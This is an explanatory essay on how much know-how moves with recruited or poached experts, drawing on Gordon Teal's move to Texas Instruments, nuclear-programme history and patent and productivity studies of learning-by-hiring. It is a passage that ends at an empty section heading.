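# How Much Know-How Moves with Recruited or Poached Experts

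## What an expert carries to a new employer, and what the employer must already have

Organisations that want a difficult technology often hire people who have already worked on it. Companies recruit engineers from their competitors, governments recruit foreign scientists, and AI developers recruit each other's researchers. They hope to gain know-how, the practical ability to make something work, as distinct from knowing facts about it. Some know-how moves with the person. How much depends on the recruit, the organisation they leave (the source) and, to a surprising degree, the organisation they join (the recipient).

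Gordon Teal's move from Bell Telephone Laboratories to Texas Instruments is a good first case because historians know what each side had before and after. At Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, Teal, a chemist, had worked out how to grow large, nearly perfect crystals of germanium and then of silicon, the raw materials of the transistor. Germanium transistors stopped working above about 75 °C. The American armed forces wanted silicon ones, but nobody was selling them. Texas Instruments, a Dallas maker of oil-prospecting instruments and military electronics, hired Teal in December 1952. His group there had a working silicon transistor by 14 April 1954, and in May he announced that the company had them in production. Texas Instruments then held a virtual monopoly until 1958, according to *The Materiality of Microelectronics* (Lécuyer and Brock, 2006).

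Hiring Teal was only part of how Texas Instruments came to make a silicon transistor. The company already had a licence to Bell's transistor patents, and its engineers had attended Bell's course for licensees and built copies of Teal's crystal-growing machines. By the end of 1952, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Lost History of the Transistor*, it was selling germanium transistors. Bell Labs lost Teal but kept Ernie Buehler, the technician who had grown silicon crystals with him. The Bell chemist Morris Tanenbaum used a crystal that Buehler grew to make a silicon transistor on 26 January 1954, eleven weeks before Teal's group made one.

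### Tacit and codified knowledge

Part of what Teal knew was codified knowledge, which existed in papers, patents and drawings that a licensee could read. The rest was tacit knowledge, which its holder has not written down and often cannot fully put into words. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, locate tacit knowledge in people and not in words, equations or diagrams. Their fuller definition, which Carrigan (2007) quotes in *Learning to build the bomb*, covers knowledge that nobody has formulated and that "perhaps cannot be" formulated. A recruit can quickly dictate what nobody bothered to write down, but if the knowledge cannot be written down, someone at the new employer has to learn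 it by working beside the recruit.

In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the historian Dennis describes two cases where documents were not enough. Physicists in the 1930s who wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, had plenty of papers from the Berkeley group that invented it, but they often failed until they brought in someone who had built one. In 1952 the United States set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore. Its designers could read everything that the first laboratory, Los Alamos, had written, but their first two tests failed. However, they were deliberately trying something different from the Los Alamos weapons, so novelty alone could account for some of the trouble. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme and makes it costlier, but seldom stops it.

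A recruit's tacit knowledge can also lose its value when somebody starts selling equipment that replaces it. When the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built most of that skill into a machine.

### What a recruit can bring

The simplest things a recruit brings are remembered facts and settings. Teal knew, for instance, that a germanium crystal grew well when the machine drew it from the melt at about 0.19 inches a minute. Practised skill is harder to pass on. Tanenbaum described Buehler as "a master craftsman" at building apparatus and growing crystals, and nobody else could have gained that skill from a list of settings.

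Experts also carry judgement about what will fail. According to Dennis, the American weapons laboratories needed roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a designer who could tell which small changes to a design mattered. Even at the height of the Cold War, they had only about fifty such people.

Knowledge of dead ends is easy to overlook because it leaves no trace in the finished product. Its value is clearest in a case of espionage. During the Second World War, the United States built three plants to make the same bomb material by three different processes, and one proved far superior. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, lists the identity of the superior process among the things that Soviet informants inside the project gave away, so Moscow could skip many of the false leads. The informants were mostly spies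 rather than recruited experts, but an engineer who changes jobs remembers failed experiments just as well and can tell a new employer what not to try without handing over a document.

Experts can also bring contacts. Teal was valuable to Texas Instruments partly because his name attracted young scientists, few of whom would otherwise have considered the company. Mark Shepherd, who ran its transistor production, said in 1993 that "we could never have attracted the stable of people that we did without him". Some people also bring documents, as the physicist Klaus Fuchs did when he passed written data from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. Documents make it harder to measure what moved in someone's head, since a courier could have delivered them.

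### What does not fit in one head

Teal could not bring Buehler's manual skill or a silicon supplier with him. The silicon in the 1954 transistor came from the chemical company DuPont at $500 a pound, and DuPont was only then beginning to offer small samples of the necessary purity. Bell's device also used DuPont silicon. If DuPont had begun offering it two years later, Teal's expertise would probably have produced very little in the meantime.

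Larger projects depend more on knowledge that is spread across many people. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent that the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. No single person held all of that knowledge. Much of it lay in shared routines for fitting one group's work to the next group's, and a member of one group may not know what the others do.

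The Soviet bomb project had able physicists and detailed intelligence, but in August 1945 the Soviets still did not know where its uranium would come from. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway puts the project's workforce in 1951 at over 600,000 people, about half of them searching for or mining uranium.

### Absorptive capacity

How much of a recruit's knowledge an employer can use depends on what the employer already knows. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, named this idea and defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on the firm's existing knowledge of related things. In one of their examples, students who had first learned the programming language Pascal learned a second language,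 LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

A firm's capacity is more than the sum of its employees' capacities. A brilliant newcomer has to explain things to colleagues, who need enough background to follow. The newcomer also has to learn who can do what, what the factory can tolerate and which problems matter, and can learn this only by spending time inside the firm. Cohen and Levinthal think hiring can make up for a firm's lack of knowledge only to a limited extent, because part of the necessary knowledge is specific to the firm. They cite earlier research that found long delays before new technical staff became integrated, especially in product and process development. Their argument about hiring is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest, since their own statistical test examined spending on research, not recruitment.

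They also describe a trap they call lockout. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may lose the ability to see what it is missing, and then see no reason to invest again. Such a firm would struggle even to pick the right person to hire.

Texas Instruments was well prepared to use Teal's knowledge because it already had a transistor line running when he arrived. Libya was much less prepared, since it tried to buy a complete nuclear weapons programme with few people able to run one. Among states that did build nuclear weapons or came close, Carrigan found that nearly all relied on their own scientists, often trained abroad, and almost never recruited foreigners for important work. This fits Cohen and Levinthal, since scientists who return home already know the institutions there, but secrecy would also explain the pattern. The Soviet Union was one exception. Holloway mentions about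 200 Germans it took for uranium enrichment and related work, including Nikolaus Riehl, who received the country's highest honour after the first Soviet test.

### Time saved, and why nobody can observe it

One way to put a number on a transfer is to ask how much sooner the recipient succeeded. Let T0 be the time it would have needed without the recruits and T1 the time it took with them. Then

time saved = T0 − T1

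share transferred = (T0 − T1) / T0

Suppose a company would have needed ten years alone but needed six with its recruits. It saved four of the ten years, a share of 40 percent.

T1 is a matter of record. T0 belongs to a history that did not happen, so somebody has to guess it, and the result is sensitive to the guess. With T1 fixed at six years:

| Guess at T0 (years) | Time saved (years) | Share transferred |
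|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 14% |
| 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 12 | 6 | 50% |
| 15 | 9 | 60% |

If the company would never have succeeded alone, T0 is infinite and the share is 100 percent, however long the work took. If the recruits slowed it down, the share is negative. The share also measures time saved rather than knowledge. If building and equipping the factory takes four years whatever anyone knows, even perfect recruits could have saved only six of the ten years. The actual recruits saved four, or two thirds of what was possible.

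Teal's case shows how uncertain estimates of T0 can be. Texas Instruments had a working silicon transistor fifteen and a half months after his first day, 1 January 1953. According to the IEEE History Center's *Oral-History:Gordon K. Teal* (1991), the speaker before him at the May 1954 conference said that his own company could not produce one for at least two years. If Texas Instruments without Teal had been in that company's position, T0 would be about forty months and the share about 62 percent. But Bell Labs made one without Teal in under thirteen months from the same starting date, and using that figure as T0 puts the share below zero. Bell is a poor stand-in for Texas Instruments because it had Buehler and years of experience, but the rival company is not obviously a better one. The starting date is also open to dispute, because Teal recalled advising the Texas engineers about half a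 year before he joined. Counting from then lowers the 62 percent to about 54.

Intelligence agencies forecast the date of the Soviet bomb before it was tested. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that five days before the test of 29 August 1949, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. British intelligence had forecast January 1951. Counting from August 1945, when Stalin made the bomb a top priority, the CIA's date implies that outside knowledge saved 49 percent of the time, and the British date implies 25 percent. Neither figure is very reliable. The forecasts left out espionage, so they resemble estimates of T0, but they were also wrong about how much uranium the Soviet Union could find, which had nothing to do with know-how. The Joint Committee estimated a saving of at least 18 months, or about 27 percent, but it based this on how far ahead the American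 project would have been with the same information, rather than on the Soviet project itself.

Researchers studying many firms can compare those that hired an expert with similar firms that did not. For a single famous case, they have no comparison group and must guess what would have happened without the hire.

### A working copy, competitive production and the next generation

Any figure for time saved also needs an endpoint, and people who disagree about how much know-how moved are often using different ones.

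A first working copy is the easiest result to achieve. Bell Labs had a working silicon transistor in January 1954 but did nothing with it because Tanenbaum thought the process was too hard to control for manufacturing. The first Soviet atomic bomb copied an American design. Yulii Khariton, who led the design work, told Holloway that they copied it because they were under pressure to be quick.

Competitive production means making a product in quantity, at a price and quality that customers accept. It depends heavily on yield, the share of manufactured units that work. Texas Instruments was making modest quantities within weeks of its first success, but Teal and the executive Patrick Haggerty did not want to depend on DuPont for silicon. A group under the chemist Willis Adcock, whom Teal had brought in from a gas company, therefore spent two years developing its own purification process, and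 full-scale production began in 1957. Teal's knowledge from Bell was only part of what this required, and the rest was new work by people who had learned the business in Dallas.

Developing the next generation unaided is a further, separate ability. In March 1955 Tanenbaum, still at Bell, made a silicon transistor by diffusion, a process in which impurities enter the crystal from a hot gas. Diffusion gave better control than the method Teal had brought to Texas, and the industry soon adopted it. A recipient that could only repeat what its recruit knew would have fallen behind within a few years. Texas Instruments kept up partly by hiring again. Adcock recruited Jack Kilby and, according to the National Academies' *Willis Alfred Adcock*, then supported the research that led to the integrated circuit in 1958. The Charles Babbage Institute's *Jack S. Kilby Interview* (1984) records that Kilby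 had come to transistors through Bell's 1952 conference, which he attended for a different employer. Teal had hired Adcock, so some of the credit for the integrated circuit belongs to the decision to hire Teal, but nobody could assign it a sensible T0.

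## Whether colleagues learn from a recruit: evidence from patents

At Texas Instruments, people who had never worked at Bell Labs adopted and improved what Teal brought from there. When a recruit's knowledge spreads to new colleagues in this way, economists call it learning-by-hiring. One company's history cannot show how often this happens, but patents can give a rough idea because they record who invented what, and for which employer, across whole industries.

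### Tracing people and ideas through patents

A patent names its inventors, the firm that owns it, its technical field and its application date. If an engineer's name appears on one company's patent in 1984 and on another company's in 1987, the engineer probably changed jobs in between. Patents also cite earlier patents on related inventions. When people at the new company start citing the engineer's old patents, researchers take this as a sign that knowledge has moved.

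A firm can cite a patent without having learned the idea by reading it. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, compare this to a doctoral student citing a supervisor's papers after learning the ideas by working with the supervisor. The patent is public, so the hiring firm could have read it at any time. If the firm starts building on it only after the inventor arrives, the inventor has probably supplied something the document lacked, though this may be only a reminder that the patent exists.

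Citations are a noisy measure of learning. Applicants add some to avoid lawsuits or clarify their claims, and patent examiners add others to patents the inventors may never have seen. Firms also have a motive to leave out patents they know about, since a citation can later help to prove that they infringed knowingly. Know-how that nobody patents is missing from the data, so a craftsman like Buehler could change employers without the move showing up.

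The record of job changes also has gaps, because inventors appear in it only if they patent at both firms. It omits recruits who stop inventing to teach colleagues, which makes learning look rarer than it is, and recruits whose knowledge proved useless, which makes learning look more common. Singh and Agrawal rely on earlier work showing that citations track flows of knowledge quite well in large samples, which is a reason to trust averages over thousands of patents more than any single citation.

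### Early studies of engineers who moved

Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, used citations to important semiconductor patents to study knowledge spillovers, in which an organisation benefits from knowledge it did not pay to create. Spillovers stayed local only in certain regions, especially Silicon Valley, and were more local where engineers moved more often between nearby firms. Agarwal, Ganco and Ziedonis (2009), in *Reputations for Toughness in Patent Enforcement*, later found that 73 percent of the inventors who left a Californian chip firm for another chip firm stayed in the same metropolitan area, against 12 percent of those who left firms elsewhere. This fits the earlier finding if engineers take know-how with them when they change jobs. But neighbouring engineers also meet socially and share suppliers, so a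 regional pattern alone cannot show that job changes keep spillovers local.

Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, followed the engineers themselves, in this case people who left American firms for foreign ones. Knowledge was more likely to move under three conditions:

- The hiring firm was less path dependent, meaning that its new work was less tied to its own past work.
- The engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew.
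- The engineer worked outside the firm's core technologies.

Moves within a country and between countries were about equally effective. Song and colleagues conclude that hiring is more useful for exploring unfamiliar technology than for reinforcing what a firm already does well.

This probably conflicts less than it seems to with Cohen and Levinthal's argument that a firm needs related knowledge before it can absorb more. Engineers enter this kind of data only if they patent at the new firm. The data therefore largely leave out employers that could do nothing with their recruits, and among the rest, the firms with the most to learn may well learn the most.

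However, tracking recruits does not show whether their new colleagues learned anything. An engineer who continues the same work at a new company will keep citing the old employer's patents, so the new employer's citations to those patents will rise even if nobody else there understands the work.

### Singh and Agrawal's comparison

Singh and Agrawal tried to separate the recruit's own work from everyone else's. They began with 3,976 American patents, applied for between 1981 and 1990, each with a single inventor who later moved to another firm. They paired each one with a control patent from the same technical class and application year, whose inventor worked at a different firm and did not move. They then counted how often the recruit's new employer cited each patent in a pair in each of the twelve years after the application.

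The obvious test is to compare the two groups after the move. The new employer then cited a recruit's patent 0.0396 times a year on average and a control patent 0.0061 times. But firms hire people whose work is good and relevant to them, and they would cite such work more often anyway. They were in fact already doing so before the hire:

| Citations per patent per year | Before the move | After the move | Change |
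|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 | +0.0256 |
| Control patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 | +0.0010 |
| Gap | 0.0089 | 0.0335 | +0.0246 |

Crediting the hire with the whole later gap of 0.0335 would overstate its effect by more than a third. Singh and Agrawal instead used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in a similar untreated group over the same period. With R for the recruits' patents and C for the controls:

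effect = (R after − R before) − (C after − C before)

= (0.0396 − 0.0140) − (0.0061 − 0.0051) = 0.0246

The control patents show how much more the firm would have cited that field anyway, for instance because it was shifting its research in that direction. The method assumes that without the hire, citations to both groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels.

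The main estimate comes from a regression version of the same idea. For patent i in year t:

citations(i,t) = a(i) + b × after(i,t) + d × recruit(i) × after(i,t) + age effect + year effect + error

The term a(i) is a separate baseline for each patent, which absorbs its lasting quality and its relevance to the firm. "After" equals 1 once the move has happened and 0 before, and "recruit" equals 1 for a recruit's patent and 0 for a control. So b is the change common to both groups after the move, and d is the extra change for recruits' patents. The age and year effects account for how citation rates vary with a patent's age and from year to year.

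Singh and Agrawal estimate d at 0.0283. Dividing that by the earlier rate of 0.0140 gives their headline figure, a 202 percent increase, or roughly a tripling. The raw averages show a smaller increase of 183 percent, from 0.0140 to 0.0396, or 176 percent after subtracting the controls' rise. The figures differ because the raw averages pool patents whose inventors moved early with patents whose inventors moved late, while the regression compares each patent with its own record and adjusts for age and year. The journal version of *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011) puts the increase at 219 percent.

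The percentage is much less robust than the absolute rise. In the original sample, citations to recruits' patents were already rising in the two years before the move, which suggested that the controls were not similar enough. Singh and Agrawal therefore matched more strictly, adding earlier citations and the inventor's experience to the criteria, which gave a smaller set of 2,543 pairs. The early rise disappeared, and the estimate hardly changed, at 0.0296 extra citations per patent a year. But the recruits' patents in this set had averaged only 0.0022 citations a year before the move, so nearly the same absolute increase amounts to more than 1,300 percent. It is safer to say that a hire leads to about one extra citation a year for every 35 patents the recruit brings.

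### Who uses the recruit's ideas

In the strictly matched sample, Singh and Agrawal removed the recruit's own citations and then those of people who had already invented something with the recruit. The increase divides as follows:

| Who cites the recruit's earlier patents | Extra citations per patent per year | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| The recruit, alone or in a team | 0.0135 | 46% |
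| The recruit's past collaborators | 0.0066 | 22% |
| Other inventors at the firm | 0.0095 | 32% |

Almost half of the increase (46 percent) comes from the recruit reusing their own ideas, and only about a third comes from people with no record of working with them. Singh and Agrawal say that the recruit's share has nothing to do with learning, which goes a little too far. They count a citation as the recruit's own whenever the recruit is on the inventing team, but the other team members may be learning a great deal, since tacit knowledge is supposed to spread through working beside the expert. The 46 percent is better read as the share of the increase in which the recruit took part.

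The pattern also lasts. The recruit's share starts at about half and stays above a third for at least eight years, whereas it should shrink quickly if colleagues gradually absorbed what the recruit knew.

An employer that loses its recruit could therefore lose much of what it gained. The recruit did no direct work on 54 percent of the increase, so the firm could reasonably hope to keep that much. The study did not measure what happened after a recruit left, though, and colleagues may have stayed out of the subject simply because the recruit was there to handle it. Sharing knowledge takes time, and a firm that already has an expert has little reason to train a second one. Some colleagues might learn the work if they had to, but by then the person best able to teach them would be gone.

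A firm's dependence on a recruit also affects who profits. A recruit who remains necessary for eight years can ask for a large part of the gains as pay, especially if other firms are bidding.

### Evidence from factory closures in Italy

These results don't prove that hiring caused the increase. A firm might decide to enter a field, hire a specialist and start using the specialist's patents in the same year, and it might have used those patents even without the hire. Singh and Agrawal acknowledge that their method cannot rule this out. A better test would use inventors who became available for reasons unrelated to the hiring firms' plans.

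*Inventors' Coworker Networks and Innovation* (Di Addario, Feng and Serafinelli, 2025) uses workplace closures in central and north-eastern Italy, a region with many small, specialised manufacturers. It matches European patent applications to social security records from 1987 to 2008. The social security records show where people worked even if they stopped patenting, which fills one of the main gaps in patent data. When an inventor lost their job in a closure, firms that already employed someone who had worked with them in the previous five years had a better chance of recruiting them. Those firms had not chosen when the inventor would become available.

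The data include 633 firms in this position. Their hiring of connected inventors jumped in the year of the closure, while their hiring of other inventors did not change. Over the five years starting with the closure, they filed an average of 0.095 more patent applications a year, or 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the yearly counts vary). This increase, about one application per firm per decade, is large relative to the average firm in the data, which filed only 0.038 a year. It is also an average over all 633 firms, most of which did not hire the inventor. Applications had not been rising before the closure. Closures that released inventors connected only to other firms in the same area and industry had no significant effect.

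To estimate the effect of an actual hire, Di Addario and colleagues treated the closure as an instrumental variable, an outside event assumed to affect a firm's patents only by changing whether it hires. They estimated that each hire added about 0.6 patent applications a year. Applications that did not list the recruit as an inventor made up 0.355 of that gain, or 59 percent. Similarly, Singh and Agrawal found that 54 percent of extra citations came without the recruit's involvement, though they measured the reuse of old inventions rather than the creation of new ones.

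The Italian result is the better evidence that colleagues benefit, but the figures for each hire rest on a strong assumption. A closure also frees the technicians who worked with the inventor, and if a firm hired several of them, the figures would attribute all their know-how to one person. The recruits were also people someone at the firm already knew. ESMT Berlin's *In hiring, the less you know, the more you'll grow*, which describes its writer's research with Vivek Tandon and Gokhan Ertug, reports that firms learn less from recruits they already know well, because more of what those recruits know is already shared. A stranger might therefore bring more new knowledge, if the firm can find and persuade one.

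### Lawsuits and non-compete clauses

Firms that lose inventors often try to limit what rivals gain. In the 1980s, Intel's chief executive reportedly ordered the company's top lawyer to file two intellectual property suits every quarter to discourage engineers from leaving with its technology. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a reputation for suing reduces what rivals gain. They traced 1,166 moves by inventors among 447 American semiconductor firms and counted the patent suits that each inventor's former employer had filed in the previous five years.

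A firm that hires an inventor normally cites the patents of the inventor's former employer more afterwards. Each additional lawsuit the former employer had recently filed reduced those citations by about 5 percent when the hiring firm was well established, and by about 10 percent when it was young, small or private. Smaller firms have good reason to be more cautious, because an average patent dispute costs $3 million to $5 million by estimates that Agarwal and colleagues quote, while obtaining a patent costs about $20,000. The lawsuits also deterred firms that the former employer had never sued. When the former employer was itself young, small or private, its lawsuits had no detectable effect.

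A firm that fears a lawsuit could hide its use of a rival's inventions instead of stopping it, and citations don't reliably show which happened. The main estimates do include citations added by patent examiners, who can restore some that applicants leave out. The result also holds without examiners' citations in the later patents, for which the researchers could tell the two kinds apart. They also found little sign that firms patented less after hiring from a litigious rival. But the lawsuits concern patented inventions. A recruit's practical judgement about what will fail is much harder to sue over, and this study cannot show whether recruits stopped passing it on.

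A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a rival for a time. If it works, the rival loses both the recruit's reuse of old ideas and whatever colleagues would have learned. California generally does not enforce such clauses, and some scholars attribute much of Silicon Valley's success to this. Singh and Agrawal cite several studies of non-competes that support a link between free movement and the spread of technology, but add that firms may invest more in research and training when they worry less about losing people. Californian employers can partly make up for the lack of non-competes with patent suits. Agarwal and colleagues expected these suits to be less effective in California than in other states, but found no significant difference.

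Stronger legal protection also changes who leaves. Armstrong, Glaeser and colleagues studied a ruling that strengthened property rights in inventions and found that the affected inventors became less likely to leave their employers. Those who did leave were relatively more likely to take jobs outside the corporate world, where they would be less useful to a rival. *More stars stay, but the brightest ones still leave* (Ganco, Ziedonis and Agarwal, 2015) found that in the semiconductor industry, a firm's reputation for suing reduced job changes among its inventors, but the very best still left. A rival recruiting from a litigious firm may therefore get fewer people, but they could include the ones it most wanted.

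## How much a hiring firm's output rises

A firm can start citing a recruit's old patents without producing anything better or more cheaply, and most firms never patent. To find out whether hiring raises output, economists have used government records of who works where and what each employer produces.

### Following workers between firms

Statistics Denmark records the age, education, occupation and pay of every resident aged 15 to 65, and which firm employed them in the last week of November. Researchers can link these records to firms' accounts. If a machinist worked at one firm in November 1999 and another in November 2000, researchers can see how well both firms were doing before the move, even if the machinist never invented anything.

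Productivity is the amount a firm produces from what it uses. The simplest measure is value added (sales minus the cost of materials and other bought-in goods) per worker. A firm can raise that figure just by buying machines, so economists often prefer total factor productivity, which is the A in

output = A × capital^a × labour^b × materials^c

The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If two firms have the same staff, machines and materials but one produces 10 percent more, its A is 10 percent higher. Better know-how raises A, but so does a strong brand or an unusually busy year.

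The main test looks at people hired last year from more productive firms, and asks whether the recipient now produces more than its inputs would predict. In simplified form:

log output = inputs + θ × gap × share + controls + error

The gap is the average difference in log productivity between the recruits' old firms and the hiring firm, measured before the move. The share is the recruits' fraction of the hiring firm's workforce. The controls include the hiring firm's past productivity and the recruits' age, education, experience and earlier pay. A positive θ means that output rises more when the recruits' old firms had a larger productivity lead or when the recruits make up more of the workforce.

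### The Danish estimates

*Productivity Spillovers across Firms through Worker Mobility* (Stoyanov and Zubanov, 2012) covers Danish manufacturing from 1995 to 2007. The data include about 668,000 job changers, according to the World Bank's account of the study. The average firm gained 0.35 percent of productivity a year by hiring workers from more productive firms, and the gain lasted about four years. It was larger when the recruits had more education, skill or tenure, but medium-skilled recruits also brought gains.

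In the Danish data, recruits from less productive firms made no difference to the hiring firm's productivity. This fits the idea that the gains come from know-how, since a hiring firm can adopt better methods and ignore worse ones. If the gains came from hiring abler people, recruits from less productive firms should lower productivity about as much as recruits from more productive firms raise it. But this argument assumes that the workers who leave less productive firms are less able, and they may be those firms' best workers.

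Firms may also recruit from better rivals because they themselves are already doing well. In Stoyanov and Zubanov's follow-up, *The distribution of the gains from spillovers through worker mobility between workers and firms* (2014), a simple regression puts θ at 0.25. The estimate falls to 0.125 with a method that uses firms' investment to detect good news they already had. Even this method would miss the effect of a new manager who recruits from better firms and reorganises the factory at the same time.

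With θ at 0.125, a firm that hires 10 percent of its workforce from firms 10 percent more productive gets

0.125 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.00125

or 0.125 percent more output from the same inputs. For Danish manufacturing as a whole, the gain is 0.1 percent a year. This is lower than the 0.35 percent in the earlier study partly because it gives large firms more weight, and in large firms these recruits are a smaller share of the staff. Without the weighting, the 2014 estimates imply about 0.2 percent. The two studies also measure productivity differently.

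Stoyanov and Zubanov calculate from θ that about a third of the knowledge behind the productivity gap is transferable. Few other statistics come as close to measuring how much know-how moves. However, they assume that knowledge accounts for the whole gap. If the old firm was ahead partly because of its brand or location, which no recruit can bring, then more than a third of its actual know-how moved.

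By the same calculation, the average recruit is nearly 10 percent more productive than similar colleagues if those colleagues learned nothing from the recruit. If they learned everything the recruit knew, the recruit would have no advantage over them, but the firm's total gain would be the same. Employment records cannot distinguish these cases, though the patent evidence suggests that recruits reuse their own ideas and colleagues learn some of them.

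Stoyanov and Zubanov found no gain in the year of hiring. The effect of a given year's recruits peaked in the third year, and over five years it added up to 0.94 percent of one year's output.

### Who keeps the gain

Recruits get very little of the value of the know-how they bring. In the 2014 study, hiring firms kept around two-thirds of the gain as profit, and existing employees received about a quarter through higher wages. The recruits received at most 8 percent and earned only about 1.1 percent more than otherwise similar colleagues.

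Stoyanov and Zubanov think the most likely reason is that employers cannot easily tell which applicants carry useful knowledge, so they do not bid against each other for it. A comparison with Norway offers some support. The economist Balsvik studied recruits there who had worked for foreign-owned firms, which employers can see on a CV. Stoyanov and Zubanov calculate that those recruits kept about 19 percent of the gain. A famous engineer with several offers could presumably keep much more, so poaching one may bring the employer less profit than the know-how transferred would suggest.

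### Recruits whom employers paid extra to get

Parrotta and Pozzoli (2012), in *The Effect of Learning by Hiring on Productivity*, used Danish data from 1995 to 2005, covering services as well as manufacturing, to identify recruits whom employers seemed to want for their knowledge. They counted only people with a degree or a technical or vocational education who received a raise of at least 5 percent, earned more than the hiring firm's average wage, and came from an employer that was not shrinking.

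One additional recruit of this kind raised the firm's value added by 1 to 2 percent. This is several times the other Danish estimates, but more than 95 percent of the observations came from firms with fewer than 50 employees, where one person is a noticeable part of the workforce. Successful firms can also afford higher pay for recruits. Parrotta and Pozzoli allow for this by assuming that firms may foresee changes in their productivity before they hire.

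The preferred measures give less weight to each additional recruit from the same firm, on the assumption that colleagues know many of the same things. Two people from one firm count as about 1.2 recruits, and ten count as about 2.8. This weighting is reasonable if any one of them can explain the old firm's methods alone, but it would understate the value of a group whose members each know a different part of a process.

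### Evidence from Germany that ability matters more

Stockinger and Wolf (2016), in *The productivity effects of worker mobility between heterogeneous firms*, found almost the opposite of the Danish pattern. They followed nearly 15,000 qualified recruits into 1,791 German manufacturing plants between 2002 and 2007. They had no output figures for the plants the recruits had left, so they ranked plants by median wage. Recruits from higher-paying plants had no detectable effect on productivity, but recruits from lower-paying plants did. In the preferred estimate, the average plant was 4.9 percent more productive than a similar plant that hired no recruits from lower-paying plants.

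That figure is hard to take literally because these recruits made up only about 0.9 percent of the workforce, so each would have had to add as much output as five average employees. A simpler regression in the same study implies an effect of under 1 percent.

Stockinger and Wolf explain the direction of the effect by which workers choose to move. Suppose a low-paying plant employs an outstanding machinist. The machinist already earns more than colleagues of the same age and training, and the plant cannot pay much more, so a better-paying plant can easily hire the machinist away. A low-paying plant can seldom hire such a worker from a high-paying one. Workers who move to higher-paying plants therefore tend to be the best at their old plant, while those who move to lower-paying plants are more ordinary.

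The wage records fit this account. Workers who moved to higher-paying plants had earned clearly more than comparable colleagues at the old plant, and their pay rose by an average of €25 a day when they moved. Workers who moved to lower-paying plants had earned only slightly above average. When Stockinger and Wolf added the recruits' wage rank at the old plant to the regression, the estimated effect of hiring from lower-paying plants fell by more than nine-tenths and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the hiring plants had gained able people rather than another plant's know-how. The wage rank was not statistically significant in that regression either, so the test supports their explanation but does not prove it.

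In a later version of the paper, Stockinger and Wolf (2018) report that the effect came mainly from workers with short tenure at their previous employer, who had little time to learn its methods. In Denmark, gains were larger when recruits had longer tenure at their previous employer, as one would expect if they were passing on what they had learned there.

The German result does not overturn the Danish one. The Danish studies also adjusted for recruits' personal earning power, and they ranked firms by productivity itself, whereas the German study used wages, a rough substitute. Among the German plants with output data, the correlation between median wage and value added per worker was only 0.55, so some plants that Stockinger and Wolf classed as superior may have had little know-how to pass on.

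Studies from New Zealand also leave open whether hiring raises productivity. In *Worker Flows, Entry and Productivity in the New Zealand Construction Industry*, Chappell, Jaffe and Le found that construction firms were 0.6 percent more productive when their recruits' previous firms were one standard deviation more productive. In *Firm Productivity Growth and the Knowledge of New Workers*, Kirker and Sanderson found a similar link across firms more generally but could not establish that hiring caused the growth.

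### From small gains to a large share of growth

In *The Role of Workers in Knowledge Diffusion Across Firms*, Akerman and Holzheu (2025) attribute over 44 percent of the growth in Sweden's average manufacturing productivity to workers changing jobs, although the gains in each firm are small.

One reason is that hiring is common and formal research is rare. In the Swedish data, 17 percent of workers leave their employer each year, while only 2 percent of firms report any research and development (R&D). Imagine an economy of 1,000 equally large firms:

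| Source of improvement | Firms affected | Gain in each | Gain averaged over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own R&D | 20 | 10% | 0.2% |
| Hiring from better firms | 500 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Hiring accounts for half of the average firm's 0.4 percent improvement, although a firm that hires gains only a twenty-fifth as much as one that does research. A small gain can also be a large part of total growth, because economies grow slowly. The Danish gain of 0.1 percent a year made up 8.2 percent of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity. Research is still necessary, since somebody has to develop the better methods before recruits can spread them.

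Akerman and Holzheu's evidence that hiring causes the gains is stronger than most. They looked for years when foreign demand fell sharply for the products of a firm's neighbours in the same industry. The neighbours then shed workers for reasons unrelated to the firm. When the struggling neighbours were highly productive, local firms hired more and their productivity growth rose by more than when the neighbours were less productive.

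Based on job moves in general, a recipient firm is estimated to close about 13 percent of the gap with a more productive source within a year. The estimate based on the trade shocks is 21 percent. A firm that had a bad year would look further behind and would probably recover anyway, which could inflate the trade-shock estimate. But firms that were ahead of their neighbours did not show a matching decline, so recovery is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

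The 44 percent figure depends heavily on a model. It is the lowest of six estimates, which run up to 93 percent, and it covers only firms whose productivity rose. Their average growth was 11 percent, compared with about 2 percent a year for all firms, so the figure does not mean that job changes produced 44 percent of Sweden's economic growth. The model also assumes that a worker's former employer loses no productivity when the worker leaves.

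Most importantly, the model allows one recruit to improve the whole firm, however large it is. If a firm of twelve people, the Swedish median, hires one person from a firm 10 percent more productive, the Danish formula predicts a gain of about 0.1 percent and the Swedish model 1.3 percent. Different measures of productivity explain some of the gap, but the two approaches also differ on how far one person's know-how spreads. The Danish figure of 8.2 percent is therefore a better guide to what ordinary recruits have been shown to add, while the Swedish 44 percent shows how large the effect could be if their knowledge spreads easily.

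### Ordinary recruits and targeted experts

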